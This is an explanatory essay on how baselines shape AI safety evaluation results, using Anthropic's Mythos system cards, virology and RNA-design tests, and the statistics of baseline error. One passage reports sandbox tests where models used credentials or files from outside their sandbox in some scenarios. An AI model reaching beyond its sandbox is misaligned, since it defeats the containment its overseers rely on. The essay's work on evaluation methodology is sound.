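# How AI safety evaluation results depend on unpublished and third-party baselines

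## What baselines do in AI safety evaluations

Claude Mythos Preview, a large language model that the company Anthropic announced in April 2026, scored 0.574 on a test of practical virology. Human experts averaged 0.221 on the same test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports both numbers. The comparison suggests that the model troubleshoots virus experiments better than the experts do, while 0.574 alone might look mediocre. Anthropic had decided to treat any score at or above the experts' average as a sign of "notable capability".

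AI safety evaluations test whether a model can do something dangerous, such as helping a person make a weapon, or tends to do something its developer does not want, such as breaking out of the closed environment in which it runs. Most of their headline results, like the virology result, compare the model's result with a reference result, called a baseline. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call human baselines vital for interpreting AI evaluations. They reviewed 115 such baselines and concluded that the usual methods are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to support claims of "super-human" performance.

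Some tests use a fixed threshold instead of a baseline. Anthropic set a threshold of 0.80 for two long tasks in which a model plans the steps of acquiring a virus, and Mythos Preview scored 0.81 and 0.94. A fixed threshold is only as informative as the argument for choosing it, which may be why evaluators so often use a baseline.

### Five kinds of baseline

Safety reports use five kinds of baseline: human scores, human completion times, control groups, earlier or rival models, and past trends. The Mythos Preview card has examples of all five.

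Like the virology average, the baseline for a biological design task that Anthropic took from Dyno Therapeutics, a company that uses AI to engineer gene therapies, is a human score. The task is to study a small set of measurements on RNA sequences, predict how other sequences will perform, and design better ones. Dyno had given the task to 57 people since 2018. Anthropic set two thresholds from their results, the 75th percentile and the best human performance. Mythos Preview's average passed the lower threshold on both prediction and design, but not the higher one.

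Evaluators use human completion times to express a model's output as hours of human work. In one of Anthropic's tests of AI research skill, the model must speed up a piece of code. Anthropic equates a fourfold speedup with one hour of work, a 200-fold speedup with eight hours and a 300-fold speedup with forty. Mythos Preview reached a 399-fold speedup. Sometimes nobody has timed a person on the task. Outside testers gave the model an unpublished machine-learning problem with five key insights to rediscover, and it found four. The testers had no direct baseline for this result, so they used people's work on a simplified version to estimate that an experienced engineer would need between several days and a week.

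A control group is the set of participants in a trial who work without the AI model under test. Evaluators need one to measure uplift, the improvement in people's performance that is due to access to the model. Anthropic asked biologists with PhD-level training to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA, and graders counted critical failures, up to a maximum of 18. Six people had only the internet. Twelve had Mythos Preview and averaged 4.3 critical failures, significantly fewer than the internet-only group. The company says that it measures uplift against the tools available in 2023, when AI models were much weaker, so the baseline it wants is a set of conditions that no longer exists. Another comparison relied on estimates instead of a control group. Anthropic's technical staff estimated their own productivity with Mythos Preview "relative to zero AI assistance",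 and their answers averaged roughly a fourfold gain.

Other models are the easiest baseline to obtain, since a developer can run the same test on each of them. Claude Opus 4.6, the model before Mythos Preview, scored 0.483 on the virology test, so Mythos Preview's 0.574 looks like a step up from an already high level. The choice of comparison model can greatly change how a result looks. By November 2026, Anthropic had moved on to the models presented in its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), a report by the security news site Help Net Security, gives the results of a test with more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain the model. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios,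 which is more than nine tenths lower than Mythos 5's 39% but almost the same as the 3.3% of Opus 5.5, a contemporary model.

Finally, an evaluator can compare a model with the trend that preceded it. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, reports the number of serious software vulnerabilities on record at 21 notable organisations. That number exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April 2026 and by 262% in May, around and after the arrival of Mythos Preview. For its own trend baseline, Anthropic combines many benchmarks into one capability score per model, fits a line to the scores over time, and divides the recent slope by the earlier one. For Mythos Preview, this ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on where the analysts placed the break between the two periods.

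### Unpublished and third-party baselines

A baseline is unpublished if outsiders cannot inspect some of its underlying data, whether that is the test items, the participants, the individual scores or the calculations. It is third-party if an organisation other than the one reporting the result collected or supplied it. Evaluations use baselines that are unpublished, third-party, both or neither.

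| | Outsiders can inspect the data | Outsiders cannot inspect the data |
|---|---|---|
| **The reporting organisation's own** | Epoch AI's 2025 count of serious vulnerabilities, which uses a public catalogue | Anthropic's earlier rate of progress, which it calculates mostly from internal benchmarks |
| **Third-party** | Epoch AI's public benchmark scores for other companies' models, which Anthropic joins to its own | Dyno's results for 57 people on unreleased RNA sequences, which Anthropic uses as its human standard |

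A baseline remains unpublished in this sense if only a summary figure is available. Readers can see that Dyno tested 57 people and roughly where the model ranked among them, but without the sequences and individual results, outsiders cannot check whether the task was fair or the 75th percentile is correct. Third-party baselines are not necessarily secret. Epoch AI's scores are easier to examine than the internal benchmarks that Anthropic sets beside them. The slope ratio depends on both, so a single headline number can draw on two cells of the table.

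Whether a baseline is third-party depends on who reports it. The virology test comes from SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation, and Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* lists it among the three biology benchmarks that AI companies use most. SecureBio reports that expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own sub-areas. That figure is a third-party baseline when Anthropic reports it, but not when SecureBio does. Other developers also use SecureBio's baselines. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) evaluates a rival model on a related SecureBio test about human pathogens, and cites SecureBio for the statement that an accuracy of 31% is above the median expert's.

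A third-party baseline is also different from third-party testing. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and Epoch AI both tested Mythos Preview before its release. Such testing provides an outside check on the model's results, but the human or historical baseline they are compared with may still come from the developer or another third party.

### How a comparison feeds a release decision

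The public sees the comparisons mainly in system cards, the reports on capabilities and safety tests that developers publish with their models. The system card for Mythos Preview is more than 240 pages long. Unusually, Anthropic published it for a model that it did not make generally available.

Developers read the results against capability thresholds, levels of ability at which their safety policies call for stronger safeguards. Anthropic's policy is its Responsible Scaling Policy, and three of its thresholds matter most here:

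- CB-1: the model can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known chemical or biological weapons.
- CB-2: the model can significantly help better-resourced groups to make novel ones, with damage far beyond that of COVID-19.
- Automated AI research: the model can replace Anthropic's research staff at competitive cost, or can dramatically speed up AI progress, for instance by doubling its pace.

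These definitions apply to Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has sections on updated versions of the last two. In the September system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic described CB-2 as the point at which a model is "functionally replacing rare expert talent", and it considers such talent the limiting factor in developing novel weapons. This threshold depends on a human baseline, because judging whether a model replaces an expert requires some measure of what the expert can do.

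Baseline comparisons are often used in rule-out evaluations, in which a model's failure counts as evidence that it lacks a dangerous ability. These evaluations test a prerequisite for the ability. A model that cannot do a task that takes a skilled person a day, for example, presumably cannot take over a research programme. Success is much weaker evidence that the model has the ability, because a model may do well on short, neatly scored tasks and badly on the long, vague ones that make up most research. Anthropic used a suite of such tasks for its automated-research threshold. Mythos Preview passed every four-hour and eight-hour mark in the suite, and the company concluded that the suite no longer provided evidence that its models were below the threshold.

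Anthropic began using the slope ratio for part of this assessment. It argues that if capabilities in general are not improving faster than before, AI cannot be speeding up their improvement, so a steady trend would rule out the feedback loop that the threshold is about. With Mythos Preview, the trend bent upwards. The bend alone was not enough to determine the cause, so Anthropic had to argue from other evidence, chiefly interviews with the people involved, that human researchers had produced the gains.

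Specialists then write up the findings, colleagues comment on them, and an executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, decides how they affect the company's assessment of risk. In 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model gave significant help towards biological and similar weapons, according to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025). Mythos Preview's virology score is part of the evidence on CB-1, a threat for which Anthropic filtered the model's conversations in real time and controlled who could be exempt from the filters. Anthropic attributes its decision to keep the model off the market largely to the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws, not to the virology score, and adds that its scaling policy did not require the decision.

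In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) distinguish descriptive claims, which give a result such as a benchmark score, from normative claims, which hold that a model is safe enough or below a threshold of concern. The 0.574 figure is descriptive, while "Mythos Preview does not cross CB-2" is a normative claim that rests on baselines and a good deal of judgement. Anthropic is open about this judgement, and wrote that the CB-2 call for the later Mythos 5 was "a much less clear judgment than for previous models".

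In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews system cards at length, agreed that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2 but asked what higher number would have changed the answer. He rejected the parallel finding on automated research, citing METR's estimate that AI was already speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside review of Mythos 5.1, points out that Anthropic already treats several models as having CB-1 abilities, so its assessment now depends on whether they can replace or speed up expert researchers. Mowshowitz's question is hard to answer from a system card because a baseline only shows how far a model is from a reference. Unless the developer also states what distance counts, two careful readers can accept the same numbers and disagree about the threshold.

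### Why organisations withhold baselines

The most obvious reason not to publish a baseline is hazardous content. The material behind a biological baseline can include the questions, the grading rubric and the protocols that participants wrote, and parts of this material could help someone cause harm. Vishwarupe and colleagues accept that even a confidential review may not be feasible for some test set-ups, such as live tests of help with weapons.

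Evaluators also withhold test items because questions and answers published on the internet can end up in the training data of later models, which may then score well from memory. Anthropic makes this point in favour of Dyno's task, describing the sequences as "unpublished and therefore uncontaminated".

Participants in human baselines also have an interest in privacy. A human baseline records how particular people performed, often on tasks close to their profession, and it is easier to guess who they were when the specialist field is small. Vishwarupe and colleagues list privacy, along with misuse, security and legal risk, among the reasons for keeping evaluation materials out of public view.

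The remaining reason for withholding details is commercial. Anthropic argued that people rather than AI had produced the gains in Mythos Preview. It called the interviews its most direct evidence for this, but also the evidence it could least substantiate in public, because the details were "research-sensitive". It gave external reviewers more of the details.

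## How an error in the baseline changes the conclusion

A reader who cannot inspect a baseline can still work out how much an error in it would matter. The calculation starts by splitting the published figure into three parts:

observed baseline = true value + bias + sampling noise

The true value of a baseline is the average result the intended reference group would get if evaluators could test every member under the right conditions. Sampling noise arises because evaluators test only some members, and a different sample would have given a different average. Over many repetitions, this noise averages out to zero. Bias shifts the measured average in the same direction every time, for example when a recruiter reaches mostly the weaker members of a profession.

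### Differences, ratios and thresholds

Let M be the model's score, B the true baseline, b the bias and e the sampling noise. To keep things simple, suppose that M is exact. The baseline error, b + e, then enters the three usual kinds of comparison as follows:

- Difference: M − (B + b + e), which is the true difference minus the error.
- Ratio: M ÷ (B + b + e), which is the true ratio divided by 1 + (b + e)/B.
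- Threshold at the baseline: the model appears to cross if M is at least B + b + e, that is, if its true lead is at least as large as the error.

Suppose a model succeeds at a task 40% of the time and the experts' true success rate is 10%. The model leads by 30 percentage points, and its rate is 4 times the experts' rate. If the evaluator estimates the experts' rate at 5%, the lead grows to 35 points and the ratio doubles to 8. If the estimate is 15%, the lead shrinks to 25 points and the ratio falls to 2.7. Ratios are therefore unstable when the baseline is low. Even unbiased noise in the baseline inflates the ratio on average, because 8 and 2.7 average 5.3, which is above the true ratio of 4.

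When a baseline serves as a pass-or-fail threshold, an error in it reverses the verdict only if the error is larger than the gap between the model's score and the true baseline. If experts truly average 38% and the model scores 40%, overestimating the expert average by 3 points makes the model appear to fall below the threshold. The same error would not change the verdict for a model that scores 70%. Some evaluators set the threshold at the best human score, which tends to rise with the number of participants. If individual scores were spread evenly from 0 to 100, the best score would average 80 in a group of 4 people and 98 in an equally skilled group of 49.

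### Why a small baseline limits precision

Suppose a model succeeds in 60 of 100 runs of a task and 5 of 10 people succeed, so the model leads by 10 points. The standard error, which is the typical size of the sampling noise, is √(p(1 − p)/n) for a success rate p over n independent attempts. It is 4.90 points for the model and 15.81 for the people. To compare two independent scores, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, takes the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, which gives 16.55 points here. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, so the lead is 10 points plus or minus about 32. The data are compatible with anything from the model being 22 points worse than people to it being 42 points better.

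More model runs barely help, as the same calculation shows for other sample sizes with the success rates held at 60% and 50%:

| Model runs | People | Margin on the model's score | Margin on the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | ±10 points | ±32 points |
| 10,000 | 10 | ±1 point | ±31 points |
| 100 | 100 | ±10 points | ±14 points |
| 10,000 | 100 | ±1 point | ±10 points |

Adding 90 people makes the comparison far more precise than adding 9,900 runs. But a report that gives error bars only for the model shows just the third column. Its chart would show a bar from 50.4% to 69.6% for the model and a line at 50% for people, so the model's lead would seem statistically significant. With 10,000 runs, the bar would shrink to between 59% and 61%, and the lead would look certain. Yet even if people were exactly as good as the model, there would be a 37% chance that five or fewer out of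 ten would succeed.

*Watson & Holmes* (Leelawat and Griffin, 2026) measured this effect on a reasoning test adapted from a detective board game. It ranked models against five human players and calculated how much of the uncertainty came from the players, the questions and the repeated runs. GPT-4.1 scored at the 53rd percentile of human performance. Run-to-run variation alone gave an interval from the 45th to the 61st percentile, while the small number of players alone gave one from the 1st to the 82nd. GPT-5 scored at the 98th percentile, and its interval went no lower than the 86th even with all three sources included, so a small baseline affects the conclusion less when the model is far ahead of the human players.

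Clinical researchers have the same problem when they compare new patients with a fixed group of past ones. *Outcome-blinded sample size re-estimation for externally controlled single-arm trials using baseline covariates* (Hanada and Kojima, 2026) gives a formula for the number of new patients such a trial needs. If the control figure is too noisy for the effect the trial is meant to detect, the formula has no solution, and recruiting more new patients cannot give the trial its intended power. For a baseline of ten people who succeed about half the time, the formula implies that no number of model runs would give an 80% chance of detecting a model's true lead over them if that lead is smaller than about 44 percentage points.

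The standard formula can mislead when samples are small. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints*, simulated 80,000 sets of results to check such intervals, which rely on the central limit theorem (CLT). With 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, and with smaller samples they did so even less often. For the 60-of-100 example, Newcombe's method, which they consider better for small samples, gives a lead between −18 and +38 points, so little changes. The standard formula is least reliable for success rates near 0% and 100%. If none of ten people succeeds, it gives a margin of zero, as if the evaluator had proved that people never succeed. The Wilson interval, one of the methods they recommend, extends to 28%.

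Readers also need to know whether n is the number of people or the number of answers. If ten people answer 20 questions each, the 200 answers aren't independent, because a strong participant does well on most questions. At a 50% success rate, treating the answers as independent would give a standard error of 3.5 percentage points, but the real figure could be as high as 15.8. Miller found that correcting for related questions roughly tripled the standard error on one reading test.

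An unpublished baseline also makes outsiders' comparisons less precise. When both sides answer the same questions, an evaluator can compare them question by question, which cancels out differences in difficulty. By Miller's formula, this halves the variance of the difference if the two sides have equal standard errors and their scores have a correlation of 0.5. Outsiders who have only the two averages cannot make this comparison.

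A noisy baseline is especially misleading when a study concludes that a model is no different from people, because a small enough study will rarely find a significant difference. Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026), in *Humans vs. Machines*, avoid this problem when they compare how well AI agents and people work out what a compiled program does. They test whether they can rule out that an agent is more than one point worse than top human performers, on a scale of seven, and they include the variation among the humans in the calculation. Three of nine models passed on both tasks. The one-point margin is a judgement, but the paper states it, so readers can dispute it.

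### Which way the error points

The same error can exaggerate danger in one comparison and conceal it in another:

| Baseline | If it is too low | If it is too high |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' score | False alarm: the model seems to match experts | A real crossing goes unnoticed |
| Time that people need for a task | The model's ability looks smaller | The model's ability looks larger |
| Control group's score | Uplift looks larger | Uplift looks smaller or disappears |
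| Earlier model's rate of misbehaviour | The new model looks less safe | The new model looks safer |
| Early rate of progress | Acceleration looks larger | Acceleration looks smaller or disappears |

Suppose participants would succeed 20% of the time without AI and 40% with access to a model, an uplift of 20 percentage points. If the control group scores 35%, perhaps because some members secretly used AI, the measured uplift is only 5 points, which a small trial would probably miss. Errors in a baseline trend can also change the conclusion. Suppose a capability index used to rise by 10 points a year and now rises by 15, a slope ratio of 1.5. An analyst who estimates the earlier rate at 15 points a year will find no acceleration, while one who estimates it at 7.5 will find that progress has doubled in speed.

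A single result doesn't show which way sampling noise moved it, but the direction of a bias is often easier to work out than its size. If the experts had too little time, their score is probably too low, so a model that beats it is less cause for alarm and a model that falls short of it is more reassuring. In a rule-out evaluation, the more worrying error is a baseline that is too high, because the model then seems to fall short of a level it has reached.

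### Noise, bias and mismatch

More data reduces noise but not bias, and it reduces noise slowly, since halving the standard error takes four times as many people. Suppose that professionals succeed at a task 60% of the time, but those who volunteer for the study succeed only 50% of the time. If five of ten volunteers succeed, the interval is 50% plus or minus 31 points, which contains the true value of 60%. With a thousand volunteers and the same success rate, the margin shrinks to 3 points and the interval excludes 60%.

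Adding data can increase the bias. Some clinical trials combine their own control patients with others from outside. If 50 patients come from the trial and 50 from an outside source whose average is 10 points too low, the combined average is 5 points too low. With 450 outside patients, it is 9 points too low. The simulations in *A Non-Parametric Sensitivity Analysis for Bounding Bias in Hybrid Control Trials* (2025) show the same pattern, and the paper advises against letting outside controls greatly outnumber the trial's own patients.

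A baseline can also be accurate but measured under different conditions from the result it is compared with. This mismatch can be in the people, time, tools, incentives or scoring. It enters the formulas in the same way as bias, but correcting the baseline study's mistakes would not remove it, because that study may have made none. An evaluator has to repeat one side of the comparison under the other's conditions, or estimate how much the difference in conditions changes the result. Third-party baselines are particularly prone to mismatch, since the organisation that collected the figure may not have known how anyone would later test a model.

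Who should be included in a human baseline depends on the claim being tested. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) object in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* that "human level" often means the level of graduate students, collaborators or online workers who were easy to recruit. They propose scaling scores to the world's population by using a language model to extrapolate from groups with available data. This extrapolation introduces a new source of error. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Either population would be a poor baseline for a threshold based on whether AI can replace rare experts, however large the sample.

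Test conditions can affect a human baseline as much as the skill of the people tested. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* asks evaluators to give people the same instructions, answer format and tools as the model. Time and incentives are harder to match. In Leelawat and Griffin's study, players who spent 50% longer on a case scored 0.60 points higher on average, compared with an overall human average of 1.43. The extra time may not have caused the higher scores, since more able players may have persisted longer. The researchers suspect that their payment scheme, which doubled the fee for the winner of each case, discouraged players who thought they would lose.

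Scoring errors cancel in a comparison if they affect both scores equally, but they often affect one more than the other. *HUME* (2025), a comparison of people and models on language tasks, reports that people scored 45.8% on classifying emotions, with an interval from 32.6% to 59.7%, while the best model scored 75.4%. Sampling noise cannot plausibly explain that gap. But the human annotators agreed poorly with one another, and the paper suggests that the model may have learned the quirks of the labels rather than a better understanding of emotion. Using an AI model as the grader raises a similar problem. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) points out that asking the grader more often does not reduce its bias.

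The model's score is also inexact. *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) collects evidence that rewording or reformatting a question systematically shifts AI models' performance. Ten thousand runs of one prompt therefore measure the success rate on that prompt very precisely, but that rate may be a poor estimate of the success rate on another prompt.

### Finding the tipping point

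The tipping point is the size of baseline error that would reverse the reported conclusion. A reader can find it by subtracting the published baseline from the baseline that would make the conclusion false. In the 60-of-100 example, the model's lead disappears if people succeed 60% of the time instead of 50%, so the tipping point is 10 percentage points, or one person if the baseline had ten participants.

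How large an error must be to change the conclusion depends on the claim as well as the data. Suppose that a model succeeds 60% of the time, 5 of 20 people (25%) succeed, and the report concludes that the model is at least twice as good. Half of 60% is 30%, so the claim fails if the true baseline is more than 5 points, or one person, higher than reported. The weaker claim that the model is better than people would hold for any error below 35 points. The method also works for trends. If progress went from 10 to 15 points a year and the report concludes that its speed has not doubled, the conclusion is wrong if the early rate was really 7.5 or less, so an error of 2.5 points a year is enough to change it.

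A stricter check is to find how large an error would bring the edge of the confidence interval, rather than the estimate, to zero. Suppose a model succeeds in 80 of 100 runs and 20 of 50 people succeed. The model's lead is 40 points plus or minus 16, so its lower limit is 24. A baseline error of about 24 points would remove the statistical significance, and one of 40 points would remove the lead. *A pragmatic workflow for handling missing PROM data in registry studies*, which deals with patients who do not return questionnaires, calculates both figures for a simulated treatment. An error of 4.7 points makes the benefit statistically uncertain, and one of 7.2 points eliminates it. The paper compares these figures with the differences it found between patients who responded and those who did not, which were 4 to 6 points. Errors of that size could make the benefit statistically uncertain but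 would not eliminate it.

Readers should consider baseline errors in both directions. In a simulated example in *A Practical Framework for Sensitivity Analysis in Externally Controlled Trials*, Gu, Guo and Zhang (2026) first conclude that two groups of patients respond alike to a treatment. Lowering the scores from the most influential outside source by 0.05, the smallest step they tried, overturns that conclusion, while raising them by as much as 0.20 does not.

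To calculate the basic tipping point for an AI evaluation, a reader needs only the model's score, the baseline and the exact claim. The stricter tipping point also requires the number of runs and participants. If the report gives averages of partial scores instead of success rates, √(p(1 − p)/n) is still an upper limit on the standard error, as long as scores lie between 0 and 1 and n counts independent participants. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, asks developers to state the number of human participants, their performance statistics and any differences between the human and AI tests. Those differences help a reader judge whether an error as large as the tipping point is plausible. Without the number of participants, a reader can calculate only the basic tipping point, which makes a small study look as robust as a large one.

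## Expert scores supplied by outside organisations

Whether a baseline error as large as the tipping point is plausible depends on how the baseline was produced. Other organisations supplied two of the human scores in Anthropic's biology evaluations. SecureBio provided the expert average of 0.221 on the virology test, and Dyno Therapeutics provided the results of 57 people on its RNA task.

### How evaluators build a human score

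An evaluator has to decide whose ability the score should represent. "Expert" could mean anyone with a doctorate in biology, a virologist who works on the virus in question, or one of the few specialists CB-2 refers to. A narrower definition usually raises the score and leaves fewer people to recruit. The evaluator can test only those who agree to take part, and has to give them a reason to try hard. A flat fee gives an expert little reason to spend an extra hour on a difficult question, but a prize or the prospect of a job might give them one.

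Instructions matter most when the scoring is strict, because someone who doesn't know that a half-right answer earns no credit may submit a quick guess. The evaluator also sets a time limit, decides whether participants may search the internet or run software, and chooses how to mark the answers and summarise the scores.

Wei and colleagues used the literature on measurement theory and AI evaluation to recommend how to design, carry out and report human baselines. They turned the recommendations into a checklist, which they used to review 115 baselines and which other researchers can use to plan new ones. They also published the data from the review.

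*STREAM (ChemBio)* has a similar list for system cards, which includes how the developer recruited the participants, what qualifications they had and what resources they could use. Under the standard, a developer without a human baseline should explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible, and offer another reference point. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with this standard and found that many of the recommended details appeared inconsistently and a few appeared in none of the reports.

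### The Virology Capabilities Test

Anthropic credits the Virology Capabilities Test to SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation. According to SecureBio, it has 322 questions about practical laboratory work, focusing on why an experiment went wrong. Some questions depend on an image. The test concentrates on methods with both peaceful and harmful uses, but SecureBio left out overtly hazardous material.

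SecureBio's experts often answer only some of a test's questions. The 0.221 figure is the virologists' average on questions in their own sub-areas, while a model answers the whole test, so the two averages cover different mixtures of questions. Experts would presumably do worse outside their own field, in which case virologists would average less than 0.221 on all 322 questions and the model's lead over them would be larger than it looks. The lead could instead be smaller than it looks if the sub-areas with the most experts also had the hardest questions.

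Individual scores are also erratic when each expert answers only a small subset of the questions. On World Class Biology, another of SecureBio's tests, a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 outscored every expert except one, and that person had answered only two questions in their field.

The virology test on which experts scored 0.221 presumably requires test-takers to select all the correct answers to each question. Anthropic calls it multiple-choice, which usually means one right answer per question, but SecureBio says its knowledge tests either use the select-all format or ask for a written answer. OpenAI is more explicit about a virology troubleshooting test that it lists for its model GPT-Rosalind 5.5, which it calls "multi-select". The format affects how to interpret the experts' score. If each question had five options and one right answer, guessing would earn 20%, and the experts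 would have done barely better than chance.

Select-all questions with all-or-nothing marking produce low scores even from knowledgeable people. Suppose each question has five statements, and the test-taker must judge all five correctly to earn the mark. Guessing would earn about 3%. Someone who judges each statement correctly 74% of the time would score 0.74⁵, or about 22%, if the statements are independent and equally difficult. To score 57.4%, as Mythos Preview did, a test-taker would have to judge 89.5% of statements correctly. A model that scores 2.6 times as high as the experts would therefore be only 1.2 times as accurate on each statement. The model would rank above the experts on both measures, but calling it "2.6 times as good as experts" would be misleading.

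If Anthropic had given its models an easier, single-answer version of the test, 0.221 would be the wrong baseline. The scores suggest that it did not. When SecureBio ran the test itself in April 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 52.0%, the highest of any leading model it had tested. Anthropic reports a similar score for Opus 4.6, 48.3%, and an easier version would probably have produced much higher scores. This evidence is indirect, and Anthropic could confirm which version it used by stating it in the system card.

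The experts and Mythos Preview seem to have had reasonably similar tools, since the experts had the internet and Anthropic gave the model search and research tools for its knowledge-based evaluations. But their scores are summarised differently. Anthropic tests several versions of a model, including one without safeguards, and reports the highest score because it wants to know the most the model can do. It then compares that score with the experts' average.

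The table shows how much higher the experts' average would have to be to equal each model's score. Two models have two scores because Anthropic changed its implementation of the test in September 2026 so that it could use newer models' reasoning and effort settings.

| Model | Score before the update | Score after the update | Ratio to the expert average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.483 | – | 2.2 |
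| Claude Mythos Preview | 0.574 | – | 2.6 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 2.5, then 2.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 2.7, then 2.5 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | – | 0.58 | 2.6 |

The update reversed the order of Mythos 5 and Opus 5. In July, Anthropic had described Opus 5's 0.59 as an improvement over Mythos 5's 0.56. Anthropic considers the old and new versions equivalent and doesn't think the changes reflect meaningful differences in ability. This is reasonable when comparing the models with experts, because a shift of three or four points is small beside a lead of more than thirty. But it also means that a three-point gap between two models is weak evidence of which is better at virology.

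For Mythos Preview, the tipping point is 35 points, meaning the expert average would have to be 57.4% instead of 22.1%. Even without knowing how many experts took the test, a reader can tell that sampling noise is unlikely to explain an error that large. With only six experts, the upper limit on the standard error from the previous section gives a 95% margin of 33 points, and the margin shrinks as the number of experts grows.

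SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 outscored every expert who took the test, so selecting only the best experts from the same group would not have closed the gap. A bias could explain the gap only if it lowered almost every expert's score. Too little time or effort could do this, but the experts would have to have lost more than half of the marks they could have earned. The finding that these models answer such questions better than the tested virologists therefore seems robust.

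The threshold now matters little, however, because Opus 4.6 had already scored more than twice the expert average, so passing it no longer distinguishes between new models. Anthropic wrote in June that it would treat Mythos 5 as having CB-1 abilities unless it found compelling evidence to the contrary. The virology score gave this decision "some support", alongside results from exercises in which people worked with the model.

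### Other comparisons with SecureBio's experts

Unlike Anthropic, SecureBio had collected the test's human scores itself when it ran GPT-5.5, which makes an accidental mismatch less likely. SecureBio also reports the percentage of experts that a model outperforms, which is more informative than whether the model beats their average. GPT-5.5 was at the 100th percentile on the virology test, the second model to reach it after Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

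A model that outscores every expert in a small group may not outscore everyone in the profession. If a model beats all of n randomly chosen experts, the 95% upper limit on the share of the profession that could still beat it is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is 26% for ten experts and 10% for thirty. The number of experts therefore matters a good deal for the claim that the model beats nearly all virologists, though it hardly matters for the claim that it beats the average one.

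Refusals complicate comparisons between models and experts. SecureBio reports that Claude Opus 4, an older Anthropic model, refused over half of a molecular biology test but scored higher than GPT-5.5 on the questions it did answer. On a test about dangerous human pathogens, Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions. Suppose a model refuses 50 of 100 questions and answers 30 of the others correctly. It scores 30% if refusals count as wrong and 60% if the evaluator leaves them out, so it would fall below an expert average of 40% by the first method and above it by the second. Leaving refusals out gives a better idea of what the model knows, but only if the questions it refuses are about as hard as the ones it answers. Otherwise, the evaluator is comparing scores on two different selections of questions, because the experts also answered only some of them.

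Other developers sometimes run only part of a test. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* leaves out the virology questions that need images. SecureBio publishes models' scores on the text-only questions separately, but its comparison with experts uses the full set. The experts' 22.1% average would be a poor baseline for the text-only questions if experts found them easier or harder than the ones with images.

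Beam's report also differs in using the median expert score as its reference point on the human-pathogen test, while Anthropic uses the average on the virology test. A few very high scores can pull an average well above the median, so a model could beat the median expert and still fall short of the average. SecureBio's tests of practical skills have fewer human scores. In a set of nine protein-design tasks, experts provided a baseline for only three.

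### Dyno Therapeutics' sequence-design task

The virology score mainly concerns known weapons. For CB-2, which concerns novel weapons, Anthropic uses Dyno's RNA task, in which participants predict the scores of sequences and design sequences that score higher. Participants are marked on the rank correlation between predicted and true scores, which is 1 if they put every sequence in the right order, and on the true score of their best design. Anthropic regards success as necessary but not sufficient for designing novel biological sequences, so the task can only rule out that ability.

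Dyno provided the unpublished sequences, the human results and the grading. One advantage is that the same organisation marked both sides with the same rubric. But the two sides worked under somewhat different conditions:

| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Results | 57 participants since 2018 | Eight attempts per model |
| Time | Instructions to spend no more than two to three hours | A two-hour budget for tool calls |
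| Equipment | Not stated | A graphics processor and standard scientific software |
| Other limit | Not stated | One million tokens of text |
| Marking | Dyno | Dyno, with the same rubric |

The similar time limits may not allow for similar amounts of work. People have to read, think and type within their two to three hours, while the models' two-hour limit applies to tool use. A model can write a program in seconds and spend most of its two hours running it. However, some people may have worked past three hours despite being told to stop, which would have raised the human scores and therefore the thresholds.

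### What a pool of people since 2018 represents

Anthropic describes the 57 people as coming from the "leading edge" of the US labour market for machine learning in biology, and elsewhere calls them "human candidates". These phrases suggest that Dyno used the task to assess job applicants. If so, the participants probably tried harder than most paid volunteers, but the group would exclude established specialists who were happy in their jobs and didn't want to work at Dyno. The scores may then be a good baseline for a strong applicant but a worse one for the rare experts that the CB-2 definition refers to.

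The dates of the scores also matter, because software for analysing biological sequences has improved since 2018 and later participants may have done better than equally skilled earlier ones. If the top 14 scores all came from the most recent 28 participants, the 75th percentile of the whole pool would be roughly the median of those 28. A model that scored just above it would then beat only about half of the recent participants, rather than three quarters.

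Older scores may be appropriate, since Anthropic says that it measures uplift against the tools of 2023. The later participants are a problem for that purpose because some of them may have had help from AI models, which would make the baseline too high. To find out how an unaided expert performs, readers would have to separate the participants by year and by the tools they used, but Anthropic gives only the total number and the starting year.

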